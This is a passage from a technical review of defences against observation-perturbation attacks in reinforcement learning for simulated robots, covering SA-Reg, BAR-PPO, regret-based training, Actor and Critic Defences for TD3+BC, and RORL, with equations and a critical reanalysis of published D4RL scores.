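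Their explanation is that gradient methods may fail to find a policy that is optimal both with and without an attacker, even though one exists whenever no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. A policy that is good but fragile scores badly against the strongest attacker. Training that optimises this score may have to pass through such policies to reach a better one, so it can get stuck at a robust policy with a low return. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

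The premise fits Atari games better than robots. In continuous control, the best torque usually varies with the joint angles, just as the correct output varies with $x$ in the linear example, so even a small perturbation changes the best action slightly. Some conflict between the two aims therefore remains, no matter how good the optimiser is.

The objection applies mainly to training against the strongest attacker. Li and colleagues also tested SA-Reg, whose clean return was higher than plain PPO's on two robots and within about 5% of it on the others. They trained 17 agents per baseline and reported the median agent. Each cell gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks.

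| Robot | Plain PPO | Strongest attacker | SA-Reg | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3518 / 1286 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4875 / 997 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4780 / 1443 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5367 / 2355 | 5024 / 2825 |

Li and colleagues propose BAR-PPO as a remedy. It still trains on attacked returns, but its attacker looks for the largest change in the action distribution, as the Actor Attack does, rather than the lowest return. This weaker attacker leaves fewer suboptimal policies where training can get stuck. BAR-PPO also mixes in the clean objective. It has the highest worst-case return on all four robots, and its clean return is at most 7% below that of plain PPO.

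So a smoothness penalty need not lower the clean return much, and occasionally it raises it. Zhang and colleagues saw the clean return on Humanoid, a robot with far more state variables, rise from 5271 to 6624 with one version of SA-Reg. But the effect depends on the penalty's weight and the other terms in the loss. In the results of Andam and colleagues, adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL lowered the clean return on all three robots, by 5% to 25%. All these agents also learn online, so a smoother policy changes the experience they collect. This may account for some of the improvement on Humanoid, but it can't happen offline, where the data is fixed.

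### Fewer changed actions, or less harmful ones

A smoothness penalty makes it harder for an attacker to change the policy's action but does not limit the consequences when an attack succeeds. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) base their alternative defence on this distinction in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. In a simulated highway task, they tested five defences against an attack that strikes only at selected moments, and counted how often it changed the agent's action. The attack succeeded in only 5% of attempts against RADIAL, the lowest rate of the five, yet RADIAL also had the lowest score, 4.16 compared with a normal score of about 22. Against their own method, RAD-CHT, the attack succeeded in 60% of attempts, but the agent still scored 20.1.

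These figures illustrate the point but are hard to reconcile with one another. The table lists six attempted attacks against RADIAL. If that is the number per episode, a 5% success rate means 0.3 changed actions per episode on average, so at least 70% of episodes should have been unaffected. For the mean score to be 4.16, the others would need to average about −38. That is possible if a crash carries a large negative score, but the paper does not break the scores down.

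The mechanism is plausible. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* illustrates it with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. In clear weather the short bridge is better. In fog a traveller should take the wide one, and steering smoothly on the narrow bridge is no substitute. A robust policy may likewise have to plan a different route, where mistakes do less harm.

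Belaire and colleagues train for this by minimising a form of regret. At each step, they take the reward for the chosen action if the observation is true, subtract the lowest reward the same action would earn in any nearby true state, and add up these differences over time:

$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z'}[\delta(z')].$$

Here $z$ is the observation and $N(z)$ is the set of true states it might represent. A car that keeps its distance from other vehicles has low regret, because its action remains safe even if the others are slightly closer than they appear.

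The method's advantage over smoothness penalties is much smaller on simulated robots than on the highway. Under the Actor Attack with $\epsilon=0.15$, its PPO version beat RADIAL by 16% on Hopper, 6% on HalfCheetah and 1% on Walker2d, but RADIAL had the higher clean return on all three. One likely reason is that a robot's torques vary continuously, so a penalty that shrinks the change in torque usually shrinks the harm as well. In the highway task, an agent picks from a short list of manoeuvres, so any changed action is a different manoeuvre. The identity with $L$ describes the continuous case, which includes TD3+BC.

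Regret would also be harder to use offline. Computing the minimum requires the reward for the same action in neighbouring states, which a log does not record, so the learner would have to estimate it. A policy can take a safer route only if the dataset contains one. If every logged crossing uses the narrow bridge, the learner cannot learn about the wide one, but a smoothness penalty can still make the narrow crossing steadier.

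## Actor and critic defences added to TD3+BC

Nguyen and colleagues defended TD3+BC with two penalties like those SR²L had used in online reinforcement learning. Their Actor Defence penalises changes in the actor's output when an attack perturbs the observation, and their Critic Defence penalises changes in the critic's estimate. On average, the Actor Defence raised the score by about five points under the Actor Attack and six under the Critic Attack. The Critic Defence raised it by about four points under the Critic Attack and did not raise it under the Actor Attack. Neither defence made a clear difference under the Robust Critic Attack. Results varied so much between robots and datasets that these averages are only a rough guide.

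### One training step

Training follows the usual TD3+BC loop on batches of 256 logged transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. With the Actor Defence, the critic update is unchanged. Before each actor update, the program holds both networks fixed and runs an attack on every state in the batch, taking five gradient steps within $\epsilon=0.05$. This gives a perturbed state $\tilde s$ for each logged state $s$. The actor then updates on

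$$L_{\text{actor}}=\mathbb E_{D}\Big[-\lambda Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))+\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|_2^2+\lambda_\pi\|\pi_\theta(\tilde s)-\pi_\theta(s)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first two terms are the TD3+BC loss, and $\lambda_\pi$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the actor outputs a torque of 0.3 at the logged state and 0.5 at the perturbed one, a squared change of 0.04. At $\lambda_\pi=10$ the penalty is 0.4, the same as the imitation term for an action 0.63 away from the logged one. At $\lambda_\pi=0.1$ the penalty is 0.004 and has little effect.

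The penalty compares the actor's output at the perturbed state with its output at the clean state, not with the logged action. An actor that ignored its observations would therefore incur no penalty, and only the value and imitation terms prevent the actor from learning to do so.

The Critic Defence attacks the batch before the critic update, which becomes

$$L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-y\big)^2+\lambda_Q\big(Q_\phi(\tilde s,a)-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

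The penalty uses the logged action in both places and changes only the state. The actor's loss is unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both terms of the critic's loss by a hundred, so a given $\lambda_Q$ gives the penalty a similar relative weight on tasks with large and small rewards.

Any attack can supply $\tilde s$. Nguyen and colleagues pair the Actor Defence with the Actor Attack as an example, because this attack maximises the defence's penalty. Their example for the Critic Defence is the Critic Attack, which searches for the observation that makes the actor choose a low-value action. The critic's estimate for the logged action may change much more at another observation in the allowed range, and the Critic Defence's penalty would not capture that change. SR²L avoids this by searching directly for the largest change in the critic's estimate. Nguyen and colleagues do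 not specify which attacks they used in training for the reported results.

Training for 500,000 iterations took 3.05 hours without a defence, 4.55 hours with the Actor Defence and 5.56 hours with the Critic Defence, increases of 49% and 82%. The Critic Defence probably takes longer because the actor updates only once for every two critic updates, so the Actor Defence has half as many batches to attack. The percentages may differ in other implementations. Fujimoto and Gu trained TD3+BC for a million steps in 39 minutes, excluding evaluation, about nine times as fast per step as the undefended baseline here. Neither defence changes the speed of a deployed policy.

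### How smoothing the critic can reach the actor

A deployed TD3+BC controller uses only the actor, so the Critic Defence can make the policy more robust only if training with a smoother critic produces a less sensitive actor. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to happen because, if the critic assigns the highest value to the same action at neighbouring states, policy improvement will make the actor's choice of action similarly stable.

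However, the penalty may remove steepness that never affected the actor. Take a critic with one state variable and one action,

$$Q(s,a)=10s-(a-2s)^2.$$

The best action is $2s$, so an actor that follows this critic changes its action by 0.1 when the observation moves by 0.05. Suppose the log contains the best action, 0, at $s=0$. Moving the state to −0.05 changes the critic's estimate for that action from 0 to −0.51. The term $10s$ accounts for 0.50 of the change but doesn't affect the actor, because it is the same for every action. The part that determines the best action accounts for only 0.01. Training could reduce the squared penalty from 0.26 to 0.0001 by removing $10s$, without changing the actor's sensitivity.

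The penalty influences the actor more when the logged action is far from the best one. For a logged action of 1 in the same state, the part that determines the best action changes by 0.21. The Critic Defence can therefore affect the actor, but indirectly, and the imitation term in TD3+BC weakens this effect further by pulling the actor towards the logged actions regardless of the critic's estimates.

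Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different algorithm, RORL. When they removed its components one at a time on Walker2d, removing critic smoothing made the least difference under attack. Removing policy smoothing mattered more, especially at perturbations above 0.2. They attribute the small effect of critic smoothing to RORL's ensemble of ten critics. TD3+BC has no such ensemble, so critic smoothing might matter more there.

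### Scores with and without the defences

Nguyen and colleagues tested each defence separately, and only on TD3+BC, although they designed the framework to fit most offline actor-critic algorithms. The table gives their mean scores over three robots with five seeds each. The last three rows are plain averages computed from their tables.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Random | Actor Attack | Critic Attack | Robust Critic Attack |
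|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | none | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| | Actor | 34.2 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| | Critic | 32.1 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 18.8 | 18.2 |
| medium-expert | none | 94.3 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| | Actor | 89.0 | 81.9 | 74.9 | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| | Critic | 96.1 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| expert | none | 106.6 | 93.2 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| | Actor | 105.4 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
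| | Critic | 102.9 | 88.2 | 72.5 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| all three (computed) | none | 77.8 | 69.5 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| | Actor | 76.2 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| | Critic | 77.0 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

The appendix results of Nguyen and colleagues do not support the claim in their introduction that the defences "consistently resulted in improved learned policy performance" across datasets, with and without attacks. Each defence is compared with undefended TD3+BC 45 times, across three robots, three datasets and five conditions. The Actor Defence has the higher mean in 27 comparisons and the Critic Defence in 20. Without an attack, the Actor Defence is ahead in six of nine comparisons, often by a fraction of a point, and the Critic Defence in three.

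The paper's more careful results section reports that the Critic Defence doesn't help on the expert and medium-replay datasets, and uses the word "consistently" only for the Actor Defence. That claim holds for averages. Over the five conditions, the Actor Defence raises the mean score by 0.6 points on medium-replay data, 3.6 on medium-expert data and 1.4 on expert data. But it often lowers the score for individual robots and attacks.

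The headline percentages are also wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give overall interquartile means of 0.53 without a defence, 0.57 with the Actor Defence and 0.55 with the Critic Defence, and describe these as improvements of 11% and 10%. The improvements calculated from these means are about 8% and 4%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values would give less than 10% and 6%.

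These overall figures probably include runs without an attack. Pooling the mean scores in the appendix from all five conditions and averaging the middle half gives 53.2, 55.9 and 55.2, close to the published figures. Leaving out the no-attack condition lowers them to 46.4, 50.2 and 48.4. The relative gains remain about 8% and 4%, but the scores under attack are lower than the published overall figures.

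### Which version of D4RL

D4RL scores are not comparable between releases. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify which release they used, but Fujimoto and Gu published TD3+BC scores for both the original (v0) and v2 datasets, so readers can compare the undefended baselines with both sets.

| Dataset | Robot | Nguyen and colleagues | Fujimoto and Gu, v0 | Fujimoto and Gu, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
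| medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 43.2 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| | Hopper | 32.0 | 31.4 | 60.9 |
| | Walker2d | 22.4 | 25.2 | 81.8 |
| medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 91.9 | 97.9 | 90.7 |
| | Hopper | 111.8 | 112.2 | 98.0 |
| | Walker2d | 79.1 | 101.1 | 110.1 |
| expert | HalfCheetah | 102.7 | 105.7 | 96.7 |
| | Hopper | 112.3 | 112.2 | 107.8 |
| | Walker2d | 104.7 | 105.7 | 110.2 |

The baselines differ from the v0 scores by 4 points on average and from the v2 scores by 17. Nguyen and colleagues almost certainly used v0, and the medium-replay scores for Hopper and Walker2d are the decisive evidence. Training for half as many steps as in the original work may explain some of the smaller differences.

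The dataset version limits what can be concluded from the medium-replay results. On v0 data, the undefended Hopper and Walker2d policies score 32 and 22 even with accurate observations, so a defence has little performance to protect. The same algorithm reaches 61 and 82 on v2 data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the Critic Defence may be ineffective with low-return data, but the weak starting policies would make any defence hard to evaluate on this data. The scores also can't be compared with those of Yang and colleagues, whose attack experiments used v2.

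Only the Walker2d medium-expert baseline fits neither version. Its mean is 22 points below the original v0 score, and its scores vary widely between seeds. Four seeds near 97 and one near 9 would produce the published mean and standard deviation. The spread is similarly large under random noise and the Actor Attack, as one would expect if the same policy had failed in every test.

A single failed baseline seed would inflate the apparent benefit of both defences. If the other four baseline policies scored about 97 without an attack and 93 under the Actor Attack, they did at least as well as the defended policies, which averaged 88 and 89 with the Actor Defence and 96 and 91 with the Critic Defence. The defended policies would still do better under the Critic Attack, averaging 70 and 60 against about 52 for those four baseline policies. Preventing failed training runs would be useful in itself,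 but one failure in five seeds isn't enough to show that either defence does so.

The failure may also depend on exactly when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline policies varies considerably between evaluations near the end of training. Their table averages the last ten evaluations of each run, which smooths out this variation, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe doing the same.

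### The Critic Defence on Walker2d

The Critic Defence looks best on medium-expert data, where it raises the mean from 36.3 to 49.4 under the Critic Attack and from 41.1 to 51.7 under the Robust Critic Attack. Both means are higher than with the Actor Defence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute its uneven results to the data. They think it works when the dataset has both high returns and wide coverage, as medium-expert data does, and fails when returns are low or the data is narrow.

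Almost all of the support for this explanation comes from Walker2d. Averaged over the five conditions, the Critic Defence changes the scores as follows.

| Robot | Medium-expert data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | +17.6 | −16.0 |
| Hopper | +5.5 | +3.9 |
| HalfCheetah | −4.5 | +1.1 |

Without Walker2d, the Critic Defence would gain 0.5 points on medium-expert data and 2.5 on expert data, the reverse of the proposed pattern. The large gain on Walker2d's medium-expert data is measured against a baseline that probably includes a failed seed.

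The loss on Walker2d's expert data is harder to dismiss because the undefended policies were stable there, with a standard deviation of 1.6 without an attack. With the Critic Defence, the clean score falls from 104.7 to 95.0, the score under the Actor Attack from 100.3 to 85.5, and the score under the Robust Critic Attack from 88.6 to 64.0. The defence seems to have made a good policy worse, possibly because a flattened critic cannot represent the real drop in value as a robot begins to topple, but the results do not test that explanation.

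### A clean loss without any gain under attack

The Actor Defence most clearly harms clean performance on HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, where the score drops from 91.9 to 66.9. The standard deviations are 6.2 and 7.4, so differences between seeds cannot plausibly explain the 25-point loss. The defence also does not improve scores under attack. The defended policy scores 32.0 under the Actor Attack, compared with 32.2 for the undefended policy, and it scores slightly or considerably lower than the undefended policy under the other attacks.

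With the defence, the robot runs no faster under the Actor Attack and much more slowly without an attack. Because the defended policy's clean score is lower, it keeps a larger percentage of that score under attack (48%, compared with 35% for the undefended policy), so comparing percentages would make the defence look like an improvement in robustness.

The mixture of behaviours in the data may be responsible. A good offline policy has to follow the expert half of a medium-expert dataset rather than the weaker half. Where the two gaits pass through similar states with different torques, the actor may need to tell them apart by small differences in the observation, which the penalty discourages it from using. The defended score lies between the 42.8 that Fujimoto and Gu obtained from medium data alone and their 105.7 from expert data. On HalfCheetah's unmixed expert data, the Actor Defence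 lowers the score by 5.4 points, and on medium-replay data it doesn't lower it at all. The Critic Defence lowers the score by 11.2 points on medium-expert data and by no more than 1 point on either of the others. On Hopper's medium-expert data, however, neither defence lowers the clean score, so mixed data alone doesn't make smoothing harmful.

A lighter penalty might have avoided the loss. The search covered weights from 0.1 to 10, and in the linear example with 17 inputs, a weight of 10 at the same $\epsilon$ reduced every useful slope by 30%. Nguyen and colleagues report only the best results, not separate scores for each weight, so it is unclear whether some setting protects HalfCheetah with a smaller loss.

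### Choosing the weight and the spread between seeds

Nguyen and colleagues tried five weights for each defence (0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10). They don't explain how they judged which results were best, or whether they chose one weight for all tasks or one per task. The baseline had no equivalent search. Even if all five weights were equally good, the best of five noisy results would tend to look better than a single baseline result.

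How much this matters depends on how they chose the weight. If they had picked the best weight separately for every robot, dataset and attack, luck alone would add about 4 points under the Critic Attack, nearly as much as the Critic Defence gained. The appendix makes this unlikely, because the Actor Defence loses to the baseline in 18 of 45 comparisons and the Critic Defence in 25. With the best of five weights picked each time, even a useless defence would lose only about one comparison in six. If they chose one weight per defence by its average score under the Critic Attack, luck would add about 2 points.

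Choosing a weight by test performance also requires the simulator, which offline learning is supposed to do without. Fujimoto and Gu tuned $\alpha$ more strictly, choosing it on two Hopper datasets with a single seed, leaving that seed out of the reported results, and using the same value on every other dataset. Results for a defence tuned this way would better indicate how it would perform on a new robot.

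The spread between seeds adds to the uncertainty. The table below gives the change in average score for each calculated attack, with a standard error that assumes the published standard deviations describe independent seeds. The standard error does not account for the search over weights.

| Attack | Actor Defence | Critic Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Attack | +4.8 ± 1.9 | −0.9 ± 1.8 |
| Critic Attack | +6.4 ± 2.2 | +4.4 ± 2.2 |
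| Robust Critic Attack | −0.3 ± 4.1 | +1.1 ± 3.9 |

The Actor Defence's gains under the Actor Attack and the Critic Attack are probably real, though smaller than they appear. The Critic Defence's gain under the Critic Attack could come mostly from noise and selection. The standard errors for the Robust Critic Attack are about twice as large, so those results are compatible with either defence giving no benefit or a gain of several points.

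### A more robust actor or a less informative critic

The gains under the Critic Attack shrink or disappear when the attacker trains a separate critic. As with EDAC, the defence may make the victim's critic a worse guide for the attack while leaving the policy about as vulnerable as before. Nguyen and colleagues don't raise this possibility, and what follows is an interpretation of their results.

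The Critic Defence probably weakens the Critic Attack by changing the victim's critic, which that attack uses, rather than by making the actor substantially less sensitive. The Actor Attack, which uses no critic, does no less damage than before. Hopper with expert data is the clearest example. With the Critic Defence, the score under the Critic Attack rises from 79.3 to 99.2, while the other scores barely change, going from 98.1 to 97.8 under the Actor Attack and from 102.4 to 102.7 under the Robust Critic Attack. If the actor had become substantially less sensitive, the Actor Attack should have become weaker too.

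The explanation is less convincing for the Actor Defence. Its penalty never enters the critic's loss, although the critic still depends on the actor through the training target. The defended policy also does better under the Actor Attack on all the expert datasets and on Hopper's medium-expert data, so its actor does seem steadier. The missing gain under the Robust Critic Attack may be due to chance in a few runs. The largest drop, from 102.4 to 87.0, is on Hopper's expert data, where the defended policies' scores have a standard deviation of 27.4. Four seeds near 101 and one near 32 would produce that mean and spread.

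A steadier actor could also still be vulnerable, because an attacker with a good Q-function can concentrate on whatever harmful changes of action remain.

The lowest mean score under any of the four attacks, averaged over the nine combinations of robot and dataset, is 38.9 with the Actor Defence, 39.3 with the Critic Defence and 35.2 without a defence. By this measure, both defences raise the score by about 4 points, and the apparent advantage of the Actor Defence disappears. Much of the improvement comes from Walker2d and Hopper with medium-expert data, one of which has the baseline with the probable failed seed. All three averages are still far below the clean average of 77.8.

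Two additional tests could distinguish a robust actor from a misleading critic without retraining any policy. One is to swap critics, as Yang and colleagues did for EDAC and RORL, and attack the defended and undefended actors through the same undefended critic. If the defended actor still performs better, it is more robust. The other is to train several attacker critics for each policy and keep the most damaging attack.

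## RORL: smoothing combined with pessimism about unfamiliar states

A smoothness penalty trains the critic to give similar values to neighbouring states, including states missing from the logged data. If a logged state has a high value, the penalty spreads that value to nearby states, and an offline agent never visits them to check whether the values are right. Yang and colleagues designed RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning) to prevent this. RORL smooths both the critic and the policy, and also lowers the value estimates at perturbed states where an ensemble of ten critics disagrees. It scored well on D4RL with accurate observations and outperformed competing methods under nearly all calculated attacks. The pessimism accounts for much more of its advantage than the smoothing does.

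### How smoothing can inflate values

Suppose a walking robot leans forward as far as its gait allows, and action $a$ is worth 100 in this state $s$, based on the logged data. In a state $\tilde s$ where the robot leans slightly further, the same action makes it fall and is worth only 20, but the log has no example of this. A symmetric smoothing penalty pulls the critic's estimate for $a$ at $\tilde s$ towards 100.

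An error at $\tilde s$ can affect the critic's training targets, even though they use only logged next states, because one set of parameters produces the estimates for all states. Raising the estimate at $\tilde s$ therefore tends to raise it at nearby states. If another logged state lies within $\epsilon$ of $s$, the penalty also acts on that state directly and raises the value of $a$ there, even if nobody tried $a$ in it. The actor then shifts towards $a$, and the inflated value enters the targets for earlier states. Yang and colleagues warn that this could lead the agent into unsafe areas.

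### Three losses for each critic

RORL builds on SAC-10, the version of SAC-N with ten critics. Each critic $Q_{\phi_i}$ learns from logged transitions with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s')}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,10}Q_{\phi'_j}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')\Big].$$

The minimum makes the target pessimistic. The logarithm is SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

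The smoothing loss compares the critic's estimates for the logged action at the clean and perturbed states:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\max_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon_Q)}\Big[(1-\tau)\,\delta_+^2+\tau\,\delta_-^2\Big],\qquad \delta=Q_{\phi_i}(\tilde s,a)-Q_{\phi_i}(s,a).$$

Here $\delta_+ = \max(\delta, 0)$ and $\delta_- = \min(\delta, 0)$. With $\tau=0.5$ the loss is symmetric, like the critic penalty in SR²L. Yang and colleagues use $\tau=0.2$, which penalises an overestimate at the perturbed state four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Their reason is that underestimating the value of an unfamiliar state does little harm offline.

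The OOD loss lowers the value of the action that the policy would choose at a perturbed state:

$$L_{\text{ood}}=\mathbb E_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon_{\text{ood}}),\ \tilde a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde s)}\Big[\big(Q_{\phi_i}(\tilde s,\tilde a)-\hat y\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat y=Q_{\phi_i}(\tilde s,\tilde a)-\lambda\,u(\tilde s,\tilde a).$$

The disagreement $u$ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates, and the optimiser treats $\hat y$ as a constant. This penalty comes from PBRL, an algorithm introduced in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). PBRL samples unfamiliar actions only at logged states, while RORL also perturbs the states.

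Each critic minimises the sum

$$\mathbb E_D\Big[\big(Q_{\phi_i}(s,a)-y\big)^2+\beta_Q L_{\text{smooth}}+\beta_{\text{ood}}L_{\text{ood}}\Big].$$

### A worked example

Suppose one critic values the logged action at 100 in the clean state, and at 104 and 94 in two perturbed states.

| Estimate at the perturbed state | $\delta$ | Loss with $\tau=0.5$ | Loss with $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | +4 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
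| 94 | −6 | 18.0 | 7.2 |

The symmetric loss selects the state with the estimate of 94, which is further from 100, and raises that estimate. RORL's loss instead selects the state with the estimate of 104 and lowers that estimate.

Suppose five of the ten critics estimate 110 for the policy's action in a perturbed state, and the other five estimate 90. The standard deviation is 10, so with $\lambda=1$ the targets become 100 and 80, and the average falls from 100 to 90. In a state that the data covers well, the estimates might be 101 and 99, and the average would fall by only 1.

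The penalty lowers every critic by the same amount, so it does not reduce the disagreement that caused it. The next update lowers the values again, and only the fit to the logged data counteracts this. For this reason, Yang and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$ on most Hopper and Walker2d datasets and reduce it during training. They found that too strong a penalty could make the whole value function negative.

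The weights give the OOD loss a much larger effect than the smoothing loss. Yang and colleagues set $\beta_Q=0.0001$ throughout and $\beta_{\text{ood}}=0.5$ for the attack tests on Walker2d. In the example, the gradient of the weighted smoothing loss with respect to the estimate of 104 is 0.00064. The gradient of the weighted OOD loss with respect to each critic's estimate is 10 when $\lambda=1$ and 1 after $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1.

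### The policy's loss and the search for perturbations

The actor maximises the smallest of the ten value estimates plus the entropy bonus, and pays a penalty for changing its action distribution under perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[-\min_j Q_{\phi_j}(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]+\beta_P\max_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon_P)}D_J\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big].$$

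The Jeffreys divergence $D_J$ is also the objective of the Actor Attack that Yang and colleagues used on CQL. The same change in the mean action produces a smaller divergence when the distribution is wide, so the policy can reduce the penalty either by steadying its mean action or by widening its distribution. Only a steadier mean helps a controller that executes the mean action. SAC probably limits the widening, because it adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the entropy near a chosen level.

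RORL approximates each maximum during training by drawing 10 or 20 random states from the allowed set and keeping the worst. This search is even weaker than the 50-sample search in some of the attacks. Yang and colleagues also trained a version that used a gradient search for half of the updates. This version was slightly more robust on HalfCheetah and slightly less robust on Walker2d. They suggest that three million training steps give even a weak search enough chances to find the harmful perturbations.

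### What the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified RORL in a linear Markov decision process, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features $\psi(s,a)\in\mathbb R^d$. The Q-function is then also linear, $Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^\top w$, and least squares can estimate $w$. The standard measure of uncertainty in such an estimate is

$$\Gamma(s,a)=c\,\sqrt{\psi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\psi(s,a)}.$$

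The matrix $\Lambda$ measures how well the training examples cover each direction in feature space, and $c$ depends on the episode length, the number of features and the required confidence. In PBRL, $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\psi\psi^\top$ over the logged and OOD samples. Smoothing adds a sum of $zz^\top$, where $z=\psi(\tilde s,a)-\psi(s,a)$ is the change in the features under a perturbation.

The theorem states that if the vectors $z$ around at least one logged state span all $d$ dimensions, the added matrix is positive definite. The uncertainty $\Gamma$ is then smaller for RORL than for PBRL at every state and action. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a bound on how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ over $T$ steps:

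$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t^{\text{RORL}}\big]\ <\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t^{\text{PBRL}}\big].$$

Both returns on the left side of the bound are for a setting with accurate observations and no attacker, and the analysis omits the policy's smoothness penalty, so the result doesn't limit how much return an attack can remove. A smaller upper bound for RORL than for PBRL also doesn't prove that RORL's actual shortfall is smaller.

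The proof has gaps even when observations are accurate. It assumes that the targets for OOD samples are correct values, but the algorithm has only its own estimates minus the disagreement. It also drops a term because it treats neighbouring states as having almost equal values, but that term can matter a great deal. Suppose one feature is zero in every logged example but varies under perturbation, and the true value rises by $w$ per unit of it. The smoothing loss pulls the estimated slope towards zero. With one correct OOD target per logged state and perturbations drawn in the same way for both losses, least squares gives a slope near $w/2$, however large the log is. But $\Gamma$ in that direction shrinks as the log grows, so with enough data the error exceeds the stated limit.

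As in the example of the leaning robot, smoothing makes the estimate look more certain without adding information about what happens in unfamiliar states. It is justified only if the true values in those states are similar.

### Scores with accurate observations

For the clean tests, Yang and colleagues trained RORL with small perturbation budgets of 0.001 to 0.01. They used all five types of v2 dataset for each robot, with four seeds per dataset. The table shows their average score for each robot.

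| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All fifteen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 63.2 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 70.2 |
| PBRL | 59.7 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| SAC-10 | 73.8 | 27.4 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| EDAC, 10 critics | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| EDAC, published | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| RORL | 74.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

RORL's average is 2.8 points above the published result for EDAC, which used 10 to 50 critics. RORL's scores also vary little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 on every dataset.

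The lead of 14.5 points over EDAC with ten critics is less informative about typical policies, because about two thirds of it comes from three datasets where EDAC was unstable. On Walker2d's expert data, for example, EDAC's mean was 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7, as would happen if two policies were good and two failed. Yang and colleagues kept EDAC's diversity weight at a default of 1 in their own runs, but chose RORL's settings separately for many of the datasets, with an initial $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 5 on Hopper and Walker2d. Choosing these settings by test score requires the simulator, as it did for the weights of the KAIST defences.

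RORL and SAC-10 score almost the same on HalfCheetah. Yang and colleagues switched off the OOD loss for this robot because ten critics already made the targets pessimistic enough. RORL's gains are on Hopper and Walker2d, where SAC-10 often fails completely.

RORL's advantage over PBRL did not extend to Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom handles a pen, a hammer, a door and a ball. RORL averaged 41.0 across the twelve datasets, and PBRL averaged 46.8. RORL did best with expert data on the hammer and door tasks, but with expert data on the ball-moving task it scored 47.8, compared with 84.5 for PBRL.

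### Scores under attack

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues retrained RORL on the three medium datasets with larger budgets, from 0.01 to 0.07 (0.005 to 0.07 in the conference version). They then attacked the policies with budgets up to 0.3, more than four times the largest used in training. The table gives mean scores over that range for the random attack and for two versions of the Actor and Critic Attacks, one using a sampling search and the other a stronger gradient search. Each cell lists RORL first, then EDAC, then SAC-10.

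| Attack | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6 / 59.2 / 60.1 | 94.1 / 95.1 / 48.2 | 84.8 / 72.2 / 0.8 |
| Actor, 50 samples | 49.5 / 44.5 / 45.6 | 91.0 / 68.3 / 37.0 | 78.4 / 69.7 / 0.8 |
| Actor, gradient | 38.0 / 33.0 / 34.2 | 56.9 / 37.2 / 23.0 | 53.9 / 45.5 / 0.9 |
| Critic, 50 samples | 43.5 / 38.1 / 39.8 | 71.0 / 62.1 / 29.2 | 51.5 / 38.3 / 0.9 |
| Critic, gradient | 28.2 / 25.0 / 25.7 | 43.3 / 35.9 / 18.5 | 34.7 / 23.7 / 1.4 |
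| Average | 43.6 / 40.0 / 41.1 | 71.2 / 59.7 / 31.2 | 60.7 / 49.9 / 1.0 |

RORL has the highest score under every calculated attack on all three robots. Its lead over EDAC is largest on Walker2d under the Actor Attack, at about 20 points with either search, and smallest on HalfCheetah. Under random noise, EDAC scores slightly higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. SAC-10's Hopper results can't be used to judge its robustness, because it scored only 0.8 on this dataset before any attack.

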